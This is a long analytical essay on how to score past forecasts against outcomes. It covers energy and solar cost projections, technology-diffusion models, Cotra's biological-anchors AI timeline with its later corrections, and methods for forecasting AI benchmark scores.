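Funk emphasised the top row and called the forecasts poor. Even that row depends on generous readings of two of the four large markets. He scored "data mining" by the sales of big data and "power grid control" as smart grids. He also listed eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had missed, including smartphones and cloud computing. The list is a useful check on omissions, which a hit rate does not measure, but he compiled it from the business press after the winners were known.

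Funk then contrasted the magazine's record with Kahn and Wiener's success rate of more than 40 per cent. The two rates measure different things. Kahn and Wiener's innovations counted as successes if they appeared within 33 years, even without any sales, whereas the magazine's picks needed a market worth more than $10 billion within 10 to 14 years.

### Errors in growth and errors in efficiency

Most of these forecasts name an event, so there is no input whose true value a scorer could enter afterwards. Energy projections are different because they usually rest on an assumption about economic growth. A country's energy use can be written as

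energy use = GDP × energy intensity

where energy intensity is the energy used per unit of GDP. Suppose a ministry's forecast of GDP is 20 per cent too high and its forecast of intensity 20 per cent too low. Its forecast of energy use is then 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the true figure, an error of only 4 per cent.

The energy shocks of the 1970s show how forecasts of the second factor, intensity, can go wrong. New Space Economy cites a 2002 review of long-range US energy forecasts from 1950 to 1980, which found that forecasters often underestimated surprises outside their models, such as the improvement in efficiency after the oil embargoes. A forecaster who missed that improvement would have overestimated energy use even with exact knowledge of future GDP. Overestimating GDP growth as well would have increased the error, and underestimating it would have offset part of the error.

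Some forecasts of energy costs have been too low and others too high. Farmer and Lafond cite work by Cooper which found that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Cost forecasts for solar power and batteries have usually been too high. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Clean technology cost projections*, cite recent research showing that many projections remain too pessimistic about both. They collected more than 33,000 projected costs from 114 studies, including successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* since 2000, so that later researchers can compare old projections with what happened.

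Forecasts and outcomes must be in the same units to be compared. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory gave the cost of large solar plants per unit of direct-current capacity in its 2015 to 2019 editions and per unit of alternating-current capacity afterwards. The compilers multiplied the older figures by 1.34 to make them comparable. Without that conversion, a projection that was exactly right would appear about 25 per cent too low.

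Two other decisions limit what the collection can show about past errors. The compilers left out the assumptions behind each projection, such as learning rates and discount rates. A user can see that a solar cost projection was too high, but needs the original study to find out whether it assumed too little production or too small a cost reduction from each doubling of production. The compilers also removed outliers that differences in region or technology could not explain. This is normal when cleaning data for planners, but it is risky when scoring forecasts, because if most projections were too pessimistic, the outliers may have been correct.

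### A diffusion forecast tested on 2017 to 2022

A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to predict how fast people will adopt the technology. In *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025) tested a method for predicting adoption before they published their forecasts. They projected the growth of eight technologies, including solar panels, wind power, heat pumps and electric cars, in up to 39 countries.

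Zielonka and Trutnevyte combined up to 72 variants of a growth model, which differ in the shape of the S-curve (slow growth, then fast, then slow again), in their assumptions about growth rates, and in how many past years they use. They ran hindcasts for 2012 to 2022, gave more weight to the variants that performed well, and validated the weighted projections out of sample on 2017 to 2022. The test was ex ante because the models are fitted only to past capacity and need no later economic or policy data.

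The actual capacities mostly fell within the projected ranges, often within the middle half. The weighted projections were more accurate than any single variant. Wind power was close to the median projection. Biogas tended to fall below it, while solar panels, heat pumps, and battery and hybrid cars tended to exceed it.

The period used to choose the weights overlaps with the final test period, so the test is free of leakage only if the weights at each forecast origin are based only on errors from before that origin. Zielonka and Trutnevyte also used later information to choose the technologies, keeping only those whose capacity had changed during the last five years in at least five countries. This rule would have excluded a technology that stalled everywhere.

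The low projections for solar also affect cost forecasts, because a Wright's law forecast based on too little production will overestimate costs. Zielonka and Trutnevyte warn that their curves may underestimate growth where a technology has already gone through more than one S-curve. In their median projection, Germany's solar capacity doubles by 2050.

### Two solar forecasts with a tested method

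Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond went further than most forecasters. Each group ran hindcasts on dozens of technologies, then used the same kind of method to publish a solar forecast. Both forecasts rely on Moore's law, so neither group supplied a production figure.

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend to the cost of electricity from home solar systems between 1977 and 2009. They forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). The ranges show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits. If errors in the logarithm of cost are normally distributed, such a range contains the outcome only 50 to 60 per cent of the time. A cost of 13 cents in 2020 would therefore have been disappointing but would not have refuted the forecast.

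Solar costs had risen shortly before 2009, so the last observed cost was well above the trend line. A forecast starting from that cost would have been higher than one starting from the trend line. Nagy and colleagues noted that industry experts expected the rise to be brief.

For 2013, partway through the forecast period, Farmer and Lafond used a worldwide solar electricity cost of 17.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, itself a projection by the International Energy Agency. From there, the cost had to fall by about 14 per cent a year to reach the central forecast of 6 cents in 2020, but by only about 5 per cent a year to fall below 12 cents. If it fell as fast as module prices had been falling, it would reach 8.8 cents, which is within the range and about 1.5 times the central forecast. This calculation is probably too favourable because, as Farmer and Lafond noted, the other parts of a solar installation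 had not become cheaper as quickly as the modules.

This is only a checkpoint, because scoring the forecast for 2020 requires the 2020 cost of home systems, without storage, in the same year's dollars as the forecast. Nagy and colleagues estimated that electricity from industrial-scale plants costs about two-thirds as much as electricity from home systems. Comparing their forecast with large solar farms would therefore make it look better or worse by a factor of about 1.5, which could be enough to change the verdict.

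Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used an average change in log price of −0.10 a year, which gives a median for 2025 of 0.82 × e^(−1.2), or about $0.25. With their values for yearly volatility and carry-over, the standard deviation of the log price after 12 years is 0.82. Two standard deviations either side of the median give a range of $0.05 to $1.27, which they treat as a 95 per cent interval. The same formula reproduces their published estimate of about a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

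The table shows where different 2025 prices would fall in this forecast. The prices are possible outcomes in 2013 dollars, not observed ones.

| Price per watt in 2025 | Distance from the median, in standard deviations | Forecast probability of this price or lower |
|---|---|---|
| $0.82 (no change) | +1.5 | 93% |
| $0.50 | +0.9 | 81% |
| $0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| $0.15 | −0.6 | 27% |
| $0.10 | −1.1 | 13% |
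| $0.05 | −2.0 | 3% |

Anyone scoring the forecast first has to adjust for inflation. If general prices rose by 40 per cent between 2013 and 2025, a module that sold for 14 cents in 2025 counts as 10 cents in 2013 prices. Skipping this adjustment would move the result by 0.4 standard deviations. The choice of price series can matter more, because Farmer and Lafond did not limit their forecast to one type of module or one country's market. If the 2025 price is 25 cents in one series and 10 cents in another, the forecast is almost perfect under the first, but under the second the outcome falls in the lowest seventh of the forecast distribution. The safest choice is to continue the series they used for the forecast, since switching would count the difference between the two series as forecast error.

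The "no change" benchmark of $0.82 is easy to beat here, because any price below about $0.45 is closer to Farmer and Lafond's median on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who had expected the logarithm of the price to fall by 0.15 a year would have given a median of $0.14, and a 2025 price below about $0.18 would be closer to that forecast than to Farmer and Lafond's.

### One technology as evidence

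Even if every solar price fell within the forecast range, that would be little evidence that the method's error bars are accurate. Suppose a sceptic believes that ranges like Farmer and Lafond's contain the outcome only 70 per cent of the time, not 95. A price within the range is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, times as probable under their claim as under the sceptic's, which makes it very weak evidence. A price outside the range would be 0.30/0.05, or 6, times as probable if the sceptic is right. Checking the forecast in every year from 2014 to 2025 would add little, because each year's price depends on the previous year's. With 20 unrelated technologies, Farmer and Lafond would expect about one miss and the sceptic about six, which is enough of a difference to begin to distinguish the two claims.

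Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, reviewed estimates of the experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Solar was the only electricity technology they considered whose estimated range was clearly positive in every study. They attribute this to solar's rapid improvement and to a standard product that works in much the same way everywhere.

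By contrast, Mueller and colleagues found that construction costs rose in their own subject, geothermal power. They identified all 514 plants built over seventy years and obtained costs for 206 of them. They estimated an experience rate of −20 per cent, meaning that costs rose by a fifth with each doubling. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −41 to −3 per cent, and adjusting for exchange rates widens it. Interviews with 51 experts suggested several reasons, including that developers used the best sites first and that what a drilling crew learns about one underground reservoir is often of little use at the next.

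In Farmer and Lafond's data, by contrast, geothermal electricity was among the most clearly improving technologies, with costs that fell by about 5 per cent a year over 26 years. The two results may be compatible, since they cover different periods and may not measure the same cost. Location may also matter, because Mueller and colleagues found an experience rate of +18 per cent in the United States and −53 per cent in New Zealand. But a forecaster who extended the falling trend to new plants around the world would still have got the direction of costs wrong.

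In a 2024 report based on expert elicitation, the International Energy Agency projected that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80 per cent by 2035. The outcome will test expert judgement against this history. Much of the hoped-for reduction depends on new drilling techniques that rely less on natural underground water. Mueller and colleagues expect these techniques to improve faster than conventional plants in suitable places, but consider a rapid worldwide fall in costs unlikely.

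## An AI timeline built from computing power, 2020 to 2026

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used computing power to forecast when "transformative AI" would become affordable. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also commissioned Mullins's study of old forecasts.

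Cotra's model treats computation as the bottleneck. Developers train an AI system by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, and they count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative system, and then when someone would be able and willing to pay for them.

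### How the model produces a date

For most of her estimates, Cotra calculated the requirement as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the system's computation per "subjective second", a second of work at human speed. Her central value was about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K and α describe how many training episodes a system of that size needs. H is the length of an episode in subjective seconds, which is roughly how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

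If an episode lasts about a second, the median requirement is around 10^31 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per second, that is 32 million years of experience. If episodes last months or years, the requirement rises to about 10^38 FLOP. Cotra called the episode length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

She repeated the estimate for six "anchors", most of them based on a biological quantity. She expected better algorithms to reduce each requirement over time, but only up to a limit.

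| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain over a lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | About 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-like computation, short training episodes | 10^31 | 3 years | About 100-fold |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | About 1,000-fold |
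| Medium horizon | Brain-like computation, longer episodes | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | About 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-like computation, episodes of up to years | 10^38 | 2 years | About 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 2 years | About 100,000-fold |

Cotra gave most weight to the three "horizon" anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined probability distribution spans more than 20 powers of ten.

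A given requirement becomes affordable in the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ 2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic saving

Cotra assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to grow from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two to two and a half years until it approached 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest national economy. She compared the computation this spending would buy with the whole distribution of requirements to get a probability for each year. Her best-guess probability was about 46 per cent by 2050, and she gave 2050 as her own median date.

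### Trends without a hindcast

Cotra published no hindcast of the model or its inputs. She projected prices and algorithmic progress from past trends, then adjusted the projections by judgement. She could have fitted the price trend to data up to 2010, for example, and checked it against 2020. She had less data on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

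She then lengthened this to between two and three and a half years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step, and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

Nobody could test the compute requirement, because no transformative system existed. The published date was therefore a forecast made before the outcome was known, and it was ex ante because Cotra had to forecast every input as well.

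### The inputs as later estimated

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander compared those inputs with later figures. He took the figures from John Crox, who in 2025 had used data from the research organisation Epoch AI to check Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson's model keeps Cotra's premise that some amount of computation would have been enough with 2020 algorithms, and adds the possibility that AI speeds up its own development.

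| Input | As assumed | As later estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $20 million at the end of 2020, $1 billion in 2025 | Growth of about 2.5 times a year |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times a year | About 1.3 to 1.6 times a year |
| Length of training runs | No separate term | Counted in the next row |
| Physical computation | About 2.8 times a year | 3.6 times a year |
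| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3 times a year | 3.0 times a year |
| Effective computation (the last two multiplied) | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |

The last three rows are Alexander's figures for Cotra and Davidson together, except the 2.8, which is implied by his other numbers. Both forecasters came close on spending and prices. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 comes from algorithms.

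Alexander argues that efficiency improves slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and that image recognition was an easy task by 2020. The method of measurement seems to matter too, because in 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu also studied image recognition and found that the computing requirement halved about every nine months.

### The date with corrected inputs

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox enters the later figures. Updating only the growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to around 2030, Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, reasoning that the best systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. He described that percentage as hard to ground in data. So part of the shift to 2030 comes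 from a new guess about the requirement, not from later measurements of the inputs.

Neither of them re-ran Cotra's own model, but the calculation for a single anchor is short. The medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and GPT-3 used 10^23, a gap of 3 × 10^11. If effective computation grows by a factor g each year, closing the gap takes

log(3 × 10^11) ÷ log(g) years

This is 20.6 years with g = 3.6, which gives 2041, and 11.2 years with g = 10.7, which gives 2031. Correcting only physical computation gives 2037, and correcting only algorithms gives 2032. The 2032 result is consistent with Alexander's view that correcting the algorithmic input alone would have brought the forecast close to today's expectations.

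The calculation assumes constant growth, but Cotra set limits. She assumed that better algorithms could reduce the computation needed for this anchor by at most a factor of 1,000, a limit they would reach in 2026 if they improved 3.0 times a year. Physical computation, growing 3.6 times a year, would have to close the rest of the gap, which would take until 2035. The training run would then need 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Cotra's figures imply that $1 bought about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so on her price trend the run would cost about $3.4 trillion, roughly ten times her limit on spending. Keeping that limit as well would delay the date further. The correction to 2031 therefore also requires dropping at least one of her limits, and the data up to 2025 cannot show where the true limits lie.

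### Half a test

Alexander's comparison is only half of an ex post test, because the corrected date cannot yet be checked against an outcome. It shows how far off the inputs were, but the model's own error, including any mistake in the compute requirement, remains unknown. The inputs are not fully known either, since any date after 2025 relies on projected growth.

The corrected model now agrees with many experts, but this is weak support for it. Matching other forecasts of 2030 does not test the model's forecast against an event, and the people who made those forecasts had seen much of the same data.

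However, events can already count against very low estimates of the computation required. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 10^25.9 FLOP, which is below the median for each of the six anchors. After adjusting for five years of algorithmic progress at 3.0 times a year, this is equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28. No transformative system appeared, so that anchor looks too low. The evidence is not decisive, because Davidson's version of the premise allows researchers two to five years to learn how to use the extra computation. At the same growth rate, the largest training run would reach the short-horizon anchor's median in about 2028, again in 2020 terms.

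### How uncertain is the "realised" input?

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from how much computation different models needed to reach the same score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses the relation between training computation and the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimates algorithmic progress at a factor of about 3.5 a year.

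The table shows the effect on the medium-horizon anchor if physical computation grows by 3.6 times a year and there are no limits.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Improvement per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end (22 months) | 1.5 times | 2036 |
| Ho and colleagues, central (8 months) | 2.8 times | 2031 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 2030 |
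| Ho and colleagues, fast end (2 months) | 64 times | 2025 |

The last row gives an arrival date for transformative AI that has already passed, so either the rate in that row or the requirement must be wrong. The other estimates still differ by six years.

The estimates may also share a bias. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, a regression will attribute some of the algorithmic progress to computation and underestimate it, and if the best algorithms come from developers with little computation, it will overestimate that progress. Attempts to add up the gains from individual inventions have sometimes found surprisingly little progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that one important change, the "mixture of experts" design that uses only part of a network at a time, contributed a factor of two or three. It cites research in which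 five other well-known improvements together contributed a factor of less than 1.5. Epoch AI's 2026 article on the subject is titled *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Was the compute requirement the real mistake?

Many critics think Alexander has blamed the wrong input. They say anyone could extrapolate spending and chip prices, and the difficult part was working out how much computation a transformative system needs. Cotra's answers ranged from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. The evolution anchor mostly counts the nervous systems of nematode worms, and critics see no reason why that number should be relevant to training an AI. They also reject the defence that the silly anchors at either end cancel out. They argue that averaging estimates unrelated to the question does not make the result relevant, and that the estimates in the middle came from the same method.

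The arithmetic supports part of this objection. With Cotra's original growth of 3.6 times a year, the date also moves to 2031 if the requirement is lowered to 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, about 190,000 times smaller than the medium-horizon median. Even if transformative AI arrived in 2031, the date alone could not show whether her growth rate or her requirement had been wrong. Measurements of algorithmic progress since 2020 show that her growth rate was too low, but they cannot show that her requirement was right.

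Alexander replies that the most plausible anchor, a human brain with episodes of hours to days, lies near the middle of the distribution, and that keeping only this anchor barely changes the result. He concedes that this may have been luck. He also argues that errors in the requirement matter less when growth is fast. With growth of 10.7 times a year, a tenfold error moves the date by about one year, compared with 1.8 years at the original rate. A 190,000-fold error would still move it by about five years.

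Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had objected that a new kind of AI would make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander answers that no such change has occurred and that larger training runs have kept improving models predictably. Others point to 2024, when developers began to get much better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. Cotra's model counts only training computation, so it leaves out this gain. Alexander considers the change real but too small to explain a miss of twenty years. He does think Yudkowsky had one sound argument for a date before the 2050s, that researchers would find a new approach by then if the existing one was too slow.

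Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had defended the model on different grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the method was still useful for setting bounds. If so, a median that is too late matters less. But the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026, so its early bound now looks poor as well. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified a likely cause in Cotra's use of single values for price trends and algorithmic progress. As a result, the model allowed for enormous uncertainty about the requirement but almost none about how fast the gap would close.

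### Would another input have changed instead?

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten offered a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had perhaps largely determined in advance which answer was acceptable. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again, without intending to deceive anyone. The reader noted that Cotra's move to a 2040 median in 2022 followed the direction of opinion around her, and that she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events.

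If this is right, it undermines the ex post exercise, because replacing one input and holding the others fixed assumes that Cotra chose each input independently of the others. Evans and colleagues had found the same problem with the 1968 tax surcharge, where forecasters might have adjusted the rest of the model to fit the tax rate they expected.

Alexander replied that Cotra had very little choice about this input, because almost no other research on algorithmic progress existed, and that her other inputs turned out roughly right. He added that rounding the figure up instead of down would still have left the date too late. The single-anchor calculation supports this last point, since using the 16-month halving time without her adjustment moves the date from 2041 to 2037, a much smaller shift than the one to 2031.

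The reader answered that the 2022 update contained about five changes that shortened the timeline, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date without that change. This shows that Cotra had room to adjust the model, but not that she did so to reach a particular date. A hindcast would not have settled the question, because the largest judgements concerned how much computing power would be required, and there were no past data on that to withhold.

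### Tournament forecasts of the same inputs

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", who had outstanding records on earlier questions, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. They answered questions about AI benchmarks and also forecast the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training on the image-recognition task that Hernandez and Brown had studied. Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's inputs in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

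The superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra but forecast spending much less accurately. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022, which already exceeded their median forecast for the end of 2024. Even their typical 95th-percentile forecast, which they gave spending only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, was about $70 million and would not double for more than six years. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cost an estimated $400 million. By that measure, Cotra's $1 billion was too high by a factor of 2.5, while the superforecasters' $70 million was too low by a factor of nearly six.

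Her early figures are harder to score. She predicted a $20 million run by the end of 2020, and GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. But her forecasts covered completed but unannounced runs, and she thought the largest of these were already two to eight times as large as the largest published run. At that ratio, the largest unannounced run would have cost between $9 million and $37 million.

Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, though Cotra was closer. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. These forecasts are harder to compare, because the superforecasters were asked about image recognition up to 2030, while Cotra estimated progress towards a transformative system over the rest of the century. When Hadshar lowered the tournament's rate of algorithmic progress to allow for this difference, the model's results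 hardly changed.

With the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's compute requirement, the model gives a 35 per cent chance that transformative AI will be affordable by 2070 and a 60 per cent chance by 2100. Its median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters' more optimistic figure for algorithms did not offset their forecasts of spending and price. Slow growth in spending accounted for more of the delay than any other input.

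The superforecasters' own opinion was even more sceptical than these dates. In the main part of the tournament, they gave a median probability of 2.75 per cent that economic growth would exceed 15 per cent a year, a common sign of transformative AI, at some point before 2100. The experts gave 19 per cent.

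## AI benchmark forecasts, registered in advance or tested on withheld models, 2021 to 2026

Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast how AI systems would score on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare systems. A benchmark score is a much narrower target than transformative AI, but the result is known within a year or two. Some benchmark forecasts come from people's judgement, and others from curves fitted to earlier models' results.

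### Forecasts made by people

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about 16,000 questions. In July 2022 he and his colleagues published their own forecasts of the best scores models would reach on both in 2023. They considered, among other things, how much training data would be available and how fast algorithms would improve.

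These forecasts were ex ante, so later results could not leak into them. But they test the forecasters, not a method that someone else could apply. Nobody can now test how the same panel would have forecast in 2019, because its members remember what happened. A new panel may also reason differently. Christ made a similar point to Klein when he insisted on evaluating a procedure that other people could reproduce.

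A forecaster's success on several benchmarks may also reflect one lucky guess. Suppose ten questions each ask whether AI will pass a certain score on a different benchmark next year. There is an even chance that developers will find a better training method. If they do, AI has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, and otherwise a 10 per cent chance. The usual penalty for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster who gives the correct overall probability, 50 per cent, on each question scores 0.25. One who assumes the breakthrough and says 90 per cent can expect a score of 0.09 if it comes and 0.73 if it does not, an average of 0.41. The second forecaster does worse on average but still gets the better score about half the time.

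*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with questions that depend on a US presidential election. It quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

### The S-curve

Statistical methods replace the panel with a formula. Most assume that a benchmark score follows an S-curve:

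score = σ(ax + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the date or some measure of how capable a model is, and a and b are constants estimated from earlier models. The score stays near zero while the test is too hard, then climbs quickly, and levels off as it approaches 100 per cent.

Forecasts made from the flat beginning of a logistic curve can change greatly with small changes in the scores. Suppose that models with capabilities of 1 and 2 score 1 and 2 per cent on a test with 100 questions. The curve through these points gives a forecast of 14 per cent for a model with a capability of 5. If the second model had answered one more question correctly, the forecast would be 47 per cent.

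In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a related reason, which is that few models have done well on them yet. This would make forecasts of later scores too low. Combining tasks can help. According to later researchers, David Owen found in 2024 that training computation predicted average performance over many tasks but not performance on individual ones.

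### Known computation against the calendar

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict the best scores. They divided 38 language models with results on six benchmarks into four roughly equal groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and tested it on the next, then added that group to the data, refitted the method and tested it on the following group, continuing through the newest.

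Each method starts from either a model's training computation or its release date. Two methods predict the score directly. The other four first predict an overall measure of capability, either Elo or PC-1, and then convert it into a score. Elo is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

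| Intermediate step | From training computation (ex post) | From release date (ex ante) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date had smaller errors than those based on training computation in two of the three comparisons and produced the best result overall, even though the ex post tests used each later model's real training computation. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that a release date reflects better algorithms as well as greater computation. A formula based on computation alone misses improvements in algorithms.

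Release date predicts scores well only for the best models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all later models, release date had the largest error, at 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for computation, 8.0 for the Elo rating and 6.8 for PC-1. Companies release weak and strong models in the same month, so the date cannot distinguish them. The Elo and PC-1 figures are also ex post, because the tester already knew how each new model had done with users or on the other benchmarks.

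The ex ante test still used a little information from after the forecasts were made, because it counted errors only for models that turned out to set records. It also relied on few record-setting models and on test periods as short as two months, so the ranking of the six methods is uncertain. None of the six was a "no change" rule, which would have shown how much of the accuracy came from forecasting only a short way ahead.

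### One forecast worked both ways

An invented example shows how much the choice of test can matter. Suppose a coding benchmark follows this curve, where R is a model's Elo rating:

score = σ((R − 1,300)/100)

In January 2025 the best model has a rating of 1,300 and scores 50 per cent. The best rating has been rising by 100 points a year, so an ex ante forecast for a year ahead uses a rating of 1,400 and gives a score of 73 per cent. In January 2026 the best model has a rating of 1,450 and scores 85 per cent.

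Entering the true rating of 1,450 into the same curve gives an ex post forecast of 82 per cent, which is off by 3 points. The ex ante forecast is off by 12 points, and the additional 9 come from underestimating the rating. Someone planning in January 2025 would therefore have faced an error four times the ex post error.

The same mistake about the rating produces a smaller error in the forecast score near the top of the curve. A forecaster who expected a rating of 1,600 would predict a score of 95 per cent, and a model that reached 1,650 would score 97. Small errors on a nearly solved benchmark are therefore poor evidence that a forecaster anticipated the pace of progress.

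### Forecasts for January 2026

After these tests, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use tools and take many steps to complete a task. SWE-bench Verified contains software problems, Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and RE-Bench tests research engineering. The researchers predicted Elo ratings from the date, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. They used Elo even though PC-1 had done slightly better in the hindcasts, because many leading models lacked published results on some of the benchmarks that PC-1 requires.

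An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the forecasters' own simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. The forecasters therefore issued separate forecasts for simple and highly developed scaffolds.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best public scaffold | Strong performance expected |
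|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | Expert score of 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best public scaffold. The forecasts for simple scaffolds are conditional, so testing them requires running the new models with a comparable scaffold rather than relying on a public leaderboard.

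The SWE-bench forecast is also hard to score because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reported an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, and found such faulty tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems (16 per cent of all 500). If those tests rejected every correct solution, a system that didn't cheat could score no more than about 84 per cent, which is below the forecasts for both January and March.

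A system might still pass a faulty test by writing its solution in the expected form, or because it had been trained on the problem. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A score of 87 per cent would therefore only weakly confirm the forecast, and a score of 80 per cent would not clearly refute it. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

The hindcasts also provide limited support for these forecasts because they tested the method on question-and-answer benchmarks over short periods, whereas the forecasts are of agents' performance almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not allowed for models that spend more computation on each answer. The RE-Bench interval is so wide that almost no result before 2033 could contradict it.

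### Withholding larger models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, chose which models to withhold by training compute rather than release date. They collected 77 openly available models, fitted their formulas to the 47 trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and tested the formulas on the other 30.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" (2024) combined each model's scores on common benchmarks into three numbers, which captured about 97 per cent of the variation in scores. It then fitted an S-curve from those numbers to the score on each new task. On some of these tasks, earlier researchers had seen performance jump suddenly as models grew. Fitted only to models that scored slightly better than chance, the curve often predicted where the jump would occur. It was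 much more accurate than a formula based on training computation, probably because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of computation.

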